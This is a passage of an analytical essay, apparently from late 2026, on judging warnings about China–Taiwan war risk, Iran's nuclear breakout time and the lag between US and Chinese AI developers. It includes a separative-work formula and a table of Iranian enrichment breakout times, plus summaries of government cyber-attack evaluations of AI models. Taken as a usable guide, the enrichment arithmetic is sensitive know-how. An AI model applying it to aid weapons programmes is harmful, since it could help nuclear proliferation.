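A broader count suggests the opposite. In *Graceful Decline?* (2011), Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent examined 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power fell in the economic rankings, and found that the declining power responded by cutting back its commitments in between 11 and 15 of them. Beckley surveyed rising powers whose growth slowed sharply over the past 150 years and found that most of them expanded abroad. The two counts cover different cases, because a country's growth can slow without a rival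 overtaking it, and a country that is overtaken may have slowed long before. Beckley also counts the pursuit of exclusive markets and spheres of influence as expansion, so his result is weaker evidence of how often such powers start a major war.

In a 2022 article, Oriana Skylar Mastro and Derek Scissors disputed that China had peaked, arguing that it could remain a powerful competitor for a long time and did not have to act soon. The economic figures are consistent with either view. At market exchange rates, China's economy fell from about three-quarters the size of America's in 2021 to less than two-thirds in 2024, but much of this fall came from changes in exchange rates and American inflation. Adjusted for price differences, China's economy is already larger than America's. The military balance may also be most favorable to China many years after its economic growth peaks.

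Even if China has peaked, its leaders may not think so. According to *2027 Is Not Beijing's Deadline for Taking Taiwan by Force* (World Journal, 2026), Lyle Morris, a former Pentagon official now at the Asia Society, believes that Xi still hopes for peaceful unification and thinks time is on his side. If Morris is right, an economic peak gives Xi no reason to hurry, because he doesn't see that it has happened. Taylor Fravel, who studies China's use of force, has argued that China has not usually started conflicts abroad to distract people from problems at home. If so, a slowdown is less likely to lead to war for that reason, but Xi might still attack if he thought Taiwan was slipping away.

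The theory is therefore useful as a warning about motives but doesn't justify predicting a date. Brands and Beckley expected the danger to last through the 2020s, so the fact that China had not invaded Taiwan by December 2026 is only mild evidence against their forecast.

### How to calculate breakout time

Estimates for Iran look more exact because they can be partly calculated. Breakout time is how long a country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb after deciding to do so. Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to raise this share, which is about 90% in weapons-grade uranium.

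Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. If a plant turns F kilograms of uranium into P kilograms of product and leaves W kilograms of waste, the work required is

P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x)),

and p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, the waste and the starting material. Breakout time is this amount divided by the work the plant can do in a year, which is the number of centrifuges times the capacity of each.

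The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material, uses 25 kg of uranium-235 as its yardstick for one bomb, the amount in about 28 kg of weapons-grade uranium. The table shows how long Iran would take to produce that much with the 5,060 centrifuges its 2015 nuclear deal let it use for enrichment, if each does about 0.9 units of enrichment work a year.

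| Starting material | Uranium needed | Work needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | 6,070 kg | 5,360 units | 14 months |
| Enriched to 3.67% | 840 kg | 1,460 units | 4 months |
| Enriched to 20% | 147 kg | 290 units | 3 weeks |
| Enriched to 60% | 49 kg | 62 units | 5 days |

(The calculation leaves the waste from natural uranium at 0.3%, and in every other row at the enrichment of the row above. It ignores the time needed to rearrange the centrifuges.)

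Most of the work of enriching uranium comes at the beginning, when nearly all of it is the wrong isotope. By the time uranium reaches 60%, almost 99% of the work of getting to weapons grade is done. The 2015 deal let Iran keep only about 200 kg of uranium at 3.67%, roughly a quarter of what it would need for a bomb. Iran would have had to make up the rest from natural uranium, so its breakout time, the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, would have been about 12 months. This matches the American government's claim that the deal would keep breakout time at a year or more.

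Before the attacks of June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, and many more centrifuges and better ones. Stephen N R's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* reports a warning from Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, that the uranium could in theory be enough for as many as ten bombs. By the time of the attacks, breakout time for a first bomb was a matter of days.

To make a weapon from weapons-grade uranium, engineers have to turn the gas into metal, shape it, and surround it with explosives that compress it evenly. A missile warhead also has to be small enough to fit on the missile and tough enough to survive the flight. In March 2023 Milley told Congress that Iran could produce the uranium in less than two weeks but would need several more months to make a weapon. Other estimates for a missile warhead were a year or two.

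Once breakout time has fallen to a few days, reducing it further hardly changes the date of the first bomb, because building the weapon is then the slowest step. Governments still watch breakout time closely because enrichment was the part inspectors could see. A small team can design a weapon in an ordinary building, and if Iran moved its uranium out of the known sites, it might never be found again. A government that trusts its spies to detect weapons work can therefore wait longer than one that doesn't.

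Israel had another reason for haste. Ehud Barak, its defence minister, argued in 2011–12 that the date that mattered was when Iran would enter a "zone of immunity", with its centrifuges too deep underground for an attack to succeed. That date came earlier for Israel than for the United States, which had heavier bombs, so the two allies could agree about Iran's progress and still disagree about how long they could wait.

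### Thirty years of estimates

Some of the best-known claims appear below.

| Date | Source | Claim | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Benjamin Netanyahu, then a member of parliament | Iran is three to five years from being able to make a nuclear weapon | No bomb by 1997 |
| 1992 | Shimon Peres, Israel's foreign minister | Iran will have nuclear warheads by 1999 | No warheads by 1999 |
| November 2007 | US intelligence agencies | Iran stopped its weapons programme in 2003 and will probably be able to make enough uranium for a bomb between 2010 and 2015 | By 2014 the United States put breakout time at about two months, but Iran had made no bomb |
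| January 2011 | Meir Dagan, head of Israel's foreign intelligence service, Mossad | No bomb before 2015 | No bomb |
| November 2011 | Ehud Barak | In about nine months nobody will be able to do anything practical | Israel and the United States attacked in 2025, with American bombs for the deepest site |
| September 2012 | Netanyahu, as prime minister | By mid-2013 Iran could be within months or weeks of enough uranium for a bomb | Iran limited its stock of 20% uranium and agreed in November 2013 to dilute or convert it |
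| April 2024 | Grossi, for the IAEA | Iran is weeks, not months, from enough uranium for a bomb, which is not the same as having one | No verified weapons-grade production before the 2025 attacks |
| March 2025 | US intelligence agencies | Iran is not building a nuclear weapon | Israel attacked three months later |
| June 2025 | Netanyahu | Iran could have a weapon within a year, perhaps within months | Israel attacked as he announced this |

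The dates that Netanyahu and Peres gave in 1992 were far too early, but both men were largely right that Iran was interested in a bomb. Iran started a secret weapons programme in the late 1990s, and documents that Israel stole from Tehran in 2018 show that Iran planned to build five warheads. In 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 but had not got beyond feasibility and scientific studies.

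Some of the errors were underestimates. In 2003 the IAEA reported that Iran had been working on centrifuges for 18 years, mostly without telling inspectors. An outsider who relied on Iran's declarations in the 1990s would have thought it had no enrichment programme.

Dagan's forecast was one of the best, but he could also help make it come true. A computer worm called Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, had recently destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, and someone was killing Iranian nuclear scientists. If his agency helped cause the delay he predicted, his success is weaker evidence of how fast Iran would have moved if left alone.

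The later claims are mostly about capability. When Netanyahu spoke in 2012 of months or weeks, he meant the time Iran would need to produce enough enriched uranium for a bomb. Newspapers often reported such figures as the time left until Iran had a bomb, so for years people heard that Iran was weeks away and concluded that the warnings were false. Many of the warnings were roughly correct about enrichment, but Iran didn't take the final steps to build a weapon.

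### The strikes and the war of 2026

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and American bombers hit the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan nine days later. Before the strikes, Trump had dismissed his own intelligence agencies' assessment and said Iran was very close to a bomb. Afterwards he said its programme had been "obliterated". A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put the delay to the programme at a few months, while the Pentagon's spokesman said in July that it was one to two years.

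The strikes did enormous damage, but they also left outsiders knowing far less about Iran's nuclear program. Before June 2025, the IAEA inspected Iranian facilities almost daily. In November 2026, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, it still could not verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium. The agency also worries about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 and has never let it inspect. According to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed*, the agency does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains any nuclear material.

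Nobody outside Iran can now calculate a reliable breakout time, because it depends almost entirely on what happened to Iran's stockpile of 60% enriched uranium, which would fit in a few vehicles. Suppose Iran has a small hidden plant with 200 centrifuges, each doing 5 units of work a year. The plant would need about three weeks to make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb from the 60% material, almost a year and a half from uranium enriched to 3.67%, and more than five years from natural uranium.

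The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. The heaviest fighting ended in April, but negotiations to limit Iran's nuclear activities never properly began. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

By November the United States and Israel disagreed about how much time was left. JNS reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio said more military action was unnecessary because economic pressure was hurting Iran so badly. "We've got time," Trump told Reuters on 19 November, according to a newsletter by tuzarapost (2026), *President Trump Just Got Handed a Warning from Israel*. According to press reports cited in the newsletter, the head of Mossad, Roman Gofman, was urging joint strikes, and Israel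 believed Iran was using the pause to rebuild.

Politics complicates the Israeli estimate. Netanyahu was a caretaker prime minister whose rival, Gadi Eisenkot, was trying to form a government. The Times of Israel's *Trump says he doesn't support an Israeli strike on Iran* reports concerns that Netanyahu hoped to stay in office by renewing the war. He had reportedly told Eisenkot that he would step down only after finishing the job in Iran, though his office called the reports of their conversation false. Trump said Israel should wait until it had a new government. On 4 December he did not rule out strikes after that, according to Report.az's *Trump says Israel could resume strikes on Iran under new government* (2026).

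Iran maintains that its programme is peaceful and says that inspections of the bombed sites can't resume while it is under threat. In mid-November Mohammad Javad Larijani, a former senior official, said that Iran might enrich uranium to 90% for propulsion systems, but this was not an official decision. Stephen N R finds no verified evidence that Iran has moved closer to a bomb since inspections stopped, but this is less reassuring without inspectors there to look for it.

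### Can anyone grade these warnings?

A warning can prevent the event it predicts. Since Davidson spoke, Taiwan has lengthened conscription and raised its defence spending, and the US Army has moved troops and supplies closer to China. If China doesn't invade in 2027, supporters of the warning will say that deterrence worked, and critics will say that China never meant to attack.

Suppose an alarmed forecaster puts the risk of an attack this year at 40%, a calm one puts it at 5%, and we think each is equally likely to be right. If nobody prepares and no attack comes, the probability that the alarmed forecaster was right falls from 50% to 39%. But if preparations would cut either risk by three-quarters, that probability falls only to 48%. So once a government has acted on a warning, we learn almost nothing from a quiet year about whether it needed to act.

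We can learn more from evidence about the rival's reasons. The officials who spoke to Reuters attributed the delay over Taiwan mainly to the purges and the coming election, neither of which resulted from American preparations. In the Asia Society report that World Journal describes, David Finkelstein, a retired American army officer, lists six possible reasons why China has not used force. Five concern China's own politics and military, and the other is the chance that the United States would intervene. If those five account for most of the delay, Davidson's warning prevented less than its supporters think. But the reasons overlap, since Chinese leaders who doubt that their army could win presumably do so partly because the Americans might intervene.

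A strike makes a warning even harder to grade. Netanyahu said in June 2025 that Iran might be months from a weapon, and because Israel attacked, nobody will observe what Iran would have done otherwise. Soviet records later showed how accurate Soviet missiles were, and captured documents could eventually show whether Iran's leaders had decided to build a bomb, but not whether they would have changed their minds.

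The attack also changes the programme that analysts are trying to assess. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, says the country built underground sites because of American and Israeli threats, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). He has an obvious interest in blaming his enemies, but Iraq did expand its secret nuclear work after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. If Iran builds a bomb in the next few years, some people will say the warnings were right, and others will say the strikes persuaded Iran that it needed one.

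Forecasters can also move a date without withdrawing it. This is reasonable when something has changed, and the American officials who moved from 2027 to 2028 gave reasons that others can check. It is less reasonable when the danger is always the same number of years away. A forecaster might give a 50% chance of a bomb within five years, and repeat this every five years for 30 years without a bomb being built. If the odds were right each time, the chance of six such periods in a row would be only 1 in 64. Judging the forecaster only by the latest date would ignore this record.

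Even that test works only for predictions of what Iran would do. Most later estimates were of how long Iran would need to build a bomb once it had decided to, and there is no public evidence that it has made that decision since 2003.

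## How far behind are rival AI developers, and how reliable are the estimates?

Estimates of how far one AI developer trails another are easier to check than warnings about Taiwan and Iran, where the feared event may never happen. Labs release new models every few weeks, and outsiders can test them. Yet in the summer of 2026, estimates of the lag of one Chinese model, GLM-5.2, ranged from three weeks to almost seven months. Most of that spread comes from differences in what people test and how they turn a score into a date.

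### From scores to months

Researchers measure a lag by testing both sides' models on the same benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. They then find when the leader first reached the follower's current score. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on 18 November 2025 with 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind.

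A lag measured in months depends on how fast the frontier is moving. A follower that is 5 points behind has a lag of four months if the best score rises by 15 points a year, but seven and a half months if it rises by 8. So when the leader speeds up, a follower's lag in months can shrink even if the gap in ability stays the same.

Small differences in score can also change the estimated lag a lot. DeepSeek-V3.2, which the Chinese lab DeepSeek released on 1 December 2025, scores 146.5. OpenAI's o3 had reached 147.3 in April, so by strict comparison V3.2 was at least seven and a half months behind. But when Epoch AI compares countries, it treats scores within one point of each other as equal. By that rule V3.2 had caught up with o3, and its lag is less than four months, counted from August, when OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 150. The 0.8-point difference between V3.2 and o3 is much smaller than the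 uncertainty range for V3.2's score, which runs from 143 to 152.

Epoch AI's best-known recent figure depends on a similar choice. In May 2026 it reported that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed closed ones by four months on average since January. It counted an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed one was significantly better. Requiring the open model to score higher outright would give a lag of six months for the same models. Their average gap was 8 points, and the best score rose by about 12 points between April 2025 and April 2026, so a simple conversion gives eight months.

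A lag measured this way shows how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, but a government usually wants to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The two times are equal only if the follower covers the distance as fast as the leader did. A follower 8 points behind needs eight months if it improves by 12 points a year, but sixteen if it improves by 6.

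### Current measurements

Epoch AI's four-month estimate compares open models with closed ones, not China with the United States. Google and OpenAI have released some open-weight models, and Alibaba keeps the weights of some of its models private. In a separate comparison of the two countries, Epoch found that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. The two comparisons tend to give similar results because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed.

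Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has measured the lag only in cyber skills. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, four to seven months behind the leading closed models. In 2025 AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. It used 70 short tasks and several simulated networks, including one where the model must complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did better on the short tasks than on the long attack. AISI treats the result on the long attack as weaker evidence, because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks and because a model can get stuck through poor planning as well as poor hacking.

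AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before the same abilities become freely available without safeguards. But it warns that its result does not predict how soon open models will repeat the large jump that two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models on a range of subjects, including mathematics, science and software. In May 2026 it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models and roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own published results suggested it was level with American models only two months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, and some were private, so DeepSeek could not have trained on those questions.

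GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, has had the most varied tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) quotes Z.ai's claim about coding alongside CAISI's own results. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) bases its calculation on a commercial index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Comparable American model | Lag |
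|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's claim about coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 3 weeks to 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Cyber benchmarks (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| All subjects (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Long simulated attack (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

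CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers controls on exports to China, so it isn't neutral. But its cyber result for GLM-5.2 agrees with the British one, and its overall figures are close to Epoch's average for China, which leaves the developer's claim as the outlier.

A month later Moonshot released Kimi K3, whose published scores seemed to show that China had caught up. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 argued that the scores did not show this. In a joint preliminary test by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, against 28.5 for the best American models. When tested on 41 flaws in Chrome's code, the strongest American models achieved the most serious kind of break-in about 20 times, and Kimi K3 never did. It still did better than GLM-5.2, and completed the whole network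 attack in one of ten attempts. The two institutes did not estimate the lag in months.

The newest measurements are close to the older ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a result from October 2026 that puts GLM-5.3, the best open model on its cyber index, six to seven months behind. A September test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs found a gap of about seven months.

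### Why the gap so often seems to be closing

Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently shown China behind, yet people keep describing it as catching up. Six days after Kimi K3 came out, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described American AI policy as at a crossroads. In September, a headline on ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described China as closing the technology gap.

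Release dates alone can make a rival seem to be catching up. Suppose a follower releases a model every four months, and each one is four months behind the leader on the day it appears. If the leader improves steadily, the lag grows to eight months just before the next release. Journalists mostly write about the gap when a new model comes out, so three times a year they will report that the gap has narrowed, even though it still averages six months.

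Percentages can mislead as well. In October 2026 the state newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3%, the lowest on record. CAISI's method shows why such a figure can't be read as a lag. It borrows from the statistics of school exams, and gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, so that the chance of success is

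1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI then reports ability on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, and 99.8% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves 97% of the time. The same gap in ability therefore produces a difference in success rate of 43 percentage points on the harder task and less than 3 on the easier one.

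CAISI's results follow this pattern. DeepSeek V4 Pro came within 3 points of GPT-5.5 on each of three school-level mathematics tests, but trailed by 33 points on abstract puzzles and 34 on a private software test. A comparison in El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, has a similar problem. Seven models each built a website for an imaginary coffee shop. Most of the sites worked perfectly, so the test was too easy to rank the best models by ability. It did show a large difference in price, as the site cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5 and $11.91 with Kimi K3.

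Even so, the gap may really have narrowed. AISI found that it did in cyber skills between 2025 and mid-2026. But Epoch AI's estimate of the lag for open models rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Both changes are small compared with how much the rule for handling ties can alter an estimate.

### What the scores leave out

Benchmarks cover only models that outsiders can test, and Epoch AI notes that the leading closed labs do not always release their best models. If the leader holds each finished model for three months and the follower holds its own for one, comparing released models will understate the lag by two months. Chinese developers delay releases too. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 while it finished safety work.

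Developers can also tune models to well-known benchmarks. Epoch thinks the makers of open models probably do more of this, since their models tend to do worse on private tests. gleech suggests that Chinese models may cope less well with unfamiliar tasks. Tests can also underestimate models. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to improve their performance. A badly configured copy of an open model will also score too low. CAISI ran its own copies and reproduced some of the developers' published scores to guard against this.

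A follower may owe part of its progress to the leader through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 is so much weaker at cyberattacks than its published scores would lead one to expect. Several leading Chinese labs deny relying on distillation.

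ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses the broader term "drafting", from cyclists who save effort by riding behind the leader. Chinese labs can also use methods that American labs have already proven, buy the same training data more cheaply, or steal secrets. The article estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow so closely. The second figure is less certain because it must come from a model of what would have happened. But if it is roughly right, China could not keep its present speed after catching up, because it would no longer have a leader to follow.

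A lag also gives little indication of how much work each side can do with its models. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. If two countries had equally good models but one could run ten times as many copies, that country could do far more work. In cyber defence or weapons research, that could matter more than a few months' difference in quality.

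Customers can choose a lagging developer's models because they are cheaper. El Financiero reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase use Chinese models on local servers, and that the start-up Polsia cut its AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 a month by switching to a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. Polsia's founder said he would use Anthropic's models if cost were not an issue. The Chinese companies earn little from this popularity. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together make about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

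### DeepSeek in January 2025

In 2024 many people in the industry thought China was about two years behind the United States in AI. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, and supporters of the policy expected it to hold Chinese labs back. DeepSeek was a small lab owned by a Chinese hedge fund, and few people outside the field had heard of it.

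At the end of December 2024, DeepSeek released its V3 model. The technical report put the cost of the final training run, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which it had built by training V3 to reason through problems step by step. OpenAI had shown its first reasoning model, o1-preview, only four months earlier. Anyone could download R1, and Epoch AI described it at the time as rivalling OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

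DeepSeek had shown that a Chinese lab could reproduce an important new method within months, using far less computing power than most people had expected. But it had not overtaken OpenAI or shown that it could build a whole AI programme for $6 million. On some tests, R1 did not fully match even o1-preview. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses an independent benchmark called WeirdML, calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model but finds that it fell short of full parity.

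Investors reacted mainly to the cost. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any American company. Investors apparently reasoned that if good models needed so few chips, Nvidia would sell fewer. The investor Marc Andreessen described R1 as AI's "Sputnik moment", and President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. Howard Lutnick, then Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, told senators that DeepSeek had found ways around the chip controls, and promised to enforce them more strictly. Others took R1 as proof that the controls had failed.

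Investors were right that Chinese labs were closer than the usual estimate of two years, but wrong that this meant much less demand for chips. Cheaper AI led people to use more of it, and the leading labs kept building larger data centres. By July 2025 Nvidia was worth $4 trillion, well above its value before the fall.

Later evidence made DeepSeek look less exceptional. In September 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, security and even cost, although global use of Chinese models was rising fast. A low price per word does not help much if a model needs more words or more attempts to finish a task. DeepSeek's later models did better on cost, and by May 2026 V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable small American model on five of seven CAISI benchmarks.

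*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, unlike GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. That is surely an exaggeration, since many companies tried R1, but it fits the view that people took R1 too seriously at first. By mid-2026, when Chinese models could do a good deal of paid programming work, Chinese labs had become much better at making useful products, but their average lag had barely changed.

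As with Sputnik and the missile gap, people had judged a whole programme they could not see by one real and impressive achievement. Qian thinks many in Washington are still reacting to the DeepSeek shock and suspect that China has some advantage that benchmarks don't capture.

### Thirteen statements about the lag

The table compares well-known statements with what researchers measured later. For months when Epoch did not publish a figure, it uses Epoch's scores for the models available then.

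| Date | Speaker | Claim | Later measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Brad Smith, president of Microsoft | The leading labs, one of them in Beijing, are usually months apart, not years | A Chinese model first passed GPT-4 after 14 months |
| October 2023 | Robin Li, head of Baidu | Baidu's new model is in no way inferior to GPT-4 | No Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024 |
| April 2024 | Joe Tsai, chairman of Alibaba | China is perhaps two years behind | About 13 months |
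| May 2024 | Eric Schmidt, former head of Google | The US is two or three years ahead | About 14 months |
| January 2025 | Alexandr Wang, head of Scale AI | DeepSeek is roughly on par with the best American models | R1 came four months after o1-preview and did not fully match it |
| January 2025 | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | DeepSeek-V3 is close to American models 7 to 10 months older | In line with the average of 7 months since 2023 |
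| March 2025 | Kai-Fu Lee, head of the Chinese lab 01.AI | China is three months behind in some core technologies and ahead in some areas | Lowest gap since 2023: 4 months |
| June 2025 | David Sacks, White House AI adviser | China is three to six months behind | Range since 2023: 4 to 14 months |
| November 2025 | Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia | China is "nanoseconds behind" | About 7 months |
| January 2026 | Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | China may be only months behind | 5 to 9 months, depending on the rule for ties |
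| April 2026 | DeepSeek, in its own test results | V4 Pro is level with models two months old | 8 months (CAISI) |
| June 2026 | Andrew Strait, UK AISI | Open models may be five to seven months behind | 4 to 7 months in cyber skills (AISI) |
| June 2026 | Z.ai | GLM-5.2 codes at a level between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 6 months overall (CAISI) |

The estimates erred in both directions. In the spring of 2024, Tsai and Schmidt both overestimated the lag, by roughly 10 months to almost two years. From January 2025, most of the errors were underestimates. Smith was roughly right that the leaders were months apart, although 14 months is a long time in AI, and he named the wrong Chinese organisation as the one to watch.

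Most of the speakers had something to gain. Huang wanted permission to sell more chips to China, Amodei wanted to stop such sales, and Li and Z.ai were promoting their own products. Amodei's estimate was still one of the most accurate. Strait's was also close. Figueiredo (2026), in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, reported it before AISI published its results, but Strait presumably already knew of the measurements. Sacks later gave a longer figure of six to nine months, and 80,000 Hours quotes him as adding that "every month counts".

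These statements became well known partly because they were striking, so they probably make executives look worse at estimating than they are. The measurements are also flawed, because Epoch scores only models with enough public test results. If that excluded a strong Chinese model in 2023, Epoch's date for when Chinese models passed GPT-4 would be too late. Many of the speakers never defined "behind", which makes almost any figure easy to defend later.

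### Do chip controls widen the lag?

People who favour US export controls on chips argue that the controls take some years to work. Chinese companies stockpiled chips before the rules took effect, smuggled others and rented computing power in neighbouring countries. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules and could legally sell to China until late 2023. R1, which was built on V3, was therefore a poor test of the tighter controls. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was.

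A simple model shows why the effect could take so long to appear. Suppose a model's ability depends only on computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods used, and that for the leader this product grows tenfold a year. A follower with equally good methods but R times less computing power is then

12 × log₁₀(R)

months behind. If R is 10, the lag is 12 months, and if R is 20 it is less than 16, so even halving the follower's computing power costs it under four months. Now suppose the leader triples its computing power every year while controls let the follower only double its own. R grows by half each year, which adds about two months to the lag. After one year the change is too small to distinguish from the effects of a different rule for ties. After three years it is more than six months and would be hard to miss.

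(The growth rates are invented. With the 16-fold difference that 80,000 Hours gives, the formula yields just over 14 months, close to ChinaTalk's figure for a China that could not follow the leader, but this may well be a coincidence.)

Opponents of the export controls expect them to delay China's progress and hide it for a while. Chinese labs that can't buy Nvidia's chips have a reason to help Chinese manufacturers improve theirs. The labs may fall further behind while they switch to domestic chips, then recover quickly once those chips are good enough. Epoch AI found that Chinese chips are already closing the gap on paper. American officials would also find it harder to estimate China's computing power if its chips no longer came from American suppliers. On this view, a growing lag in the late 2020s could be falsely reassuring.

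This argument is weakest on software. Epoch found the programs that run Chinese chips to be bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented, and expected Chinese developers to prefer Western chips, when they could get them, for at least the next few years. China was also trying to build its own chip industry well before 2022, so the controls don't explain all of its progress. According to Gradient Flow's *China’s AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them*, a shortage of chips also slows the trial and error through which labs improve. Gradient Flow considers this effect clearest in coding agents, where it judges the American lead to be large and not shrinking.

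The two views imply different dates for the peak in American exposure to Chinese AI. If controls keep widening the lag, exposure should fall for as long as the controls last. If controls only delay China's progress, exposure will peak some years from now, and it may rise quickly after a period in which China seemed unable to keep up.

In late November 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reported signs that the controls were starting to take effect. Washington had tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rented chips to Chinese companies, and Z.ai had allegedly postponed new models because it lacked computing power. The article suggested that a lag of three to six months might grow to nine. On the Artificial Analysis index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47.

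This is the best evidence so far for the first view, but several things changed at once. Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation in October, American labs had just released new models, and Artificial Analysis had altered its index in a way that slightly hurt Chinese models. The nine-month figure is also only a forecast. DeepSeek may help separate the explanations, because it is moving from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. If it keeps up while labs that rent Nvidia chips fall behind, the controls are probably the main cause, and they may not hold China back for long. If DeepSeek slows down too, the reason could be Huawei's software or the new barriers to distillation, which it is reportedly also struggling with.

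## When are AI labs most exposed to their rivals, and have they judged it well?

A lab that knows its nearest rival is seven months behind still has to work out how that rival could harm it, and when. The rival might win its customers, steal or copy its models, or catch up while the lab has stopped training for safety reasons. These dangers peak at different times, and protecting against one can make another worse.

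A lab is most likely to lose customers when a rival has a clearly better model and switching is easy. Models start to become outdated as soon as they are released, so this risk usually peaks shortly before the lab's next release.

A lab is most exposed to theft when its security hasn't kept up with the value of its model. A model is worth stealing once its training is nearly finished, so the risk can peak before anyone outside the lab knows the model exists. Distillation, which copies a model by training another one on its outputs, works only when outsiders can use the model, so that risk jumps on the day of release. A lab that holds back a finished model is safer from distillation but still has to guard the weights.

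How much a lab loses by pausing depends on how long it pauses, how close its nearest rival is and how fast the field is moving. The field seems to be speeding up. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an account hostile to Anthropic, reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's own contribution to AI research might explain 80% of the speed-up, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. If progress is now twice as fast, a lab that pauses for a month gives up twice as much progress as before.

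### Theft and copying

We can measure a theft by the months of work it saves the thief. Suppose a thief would need eight months to match a new model through its own research. Stealing the model immediately saves it eight months, but stealing it three months later saves only five. Suppose also that the lab's security leaves a 4% chance of theft each month, and that six weeks of work would cut this to 1%.

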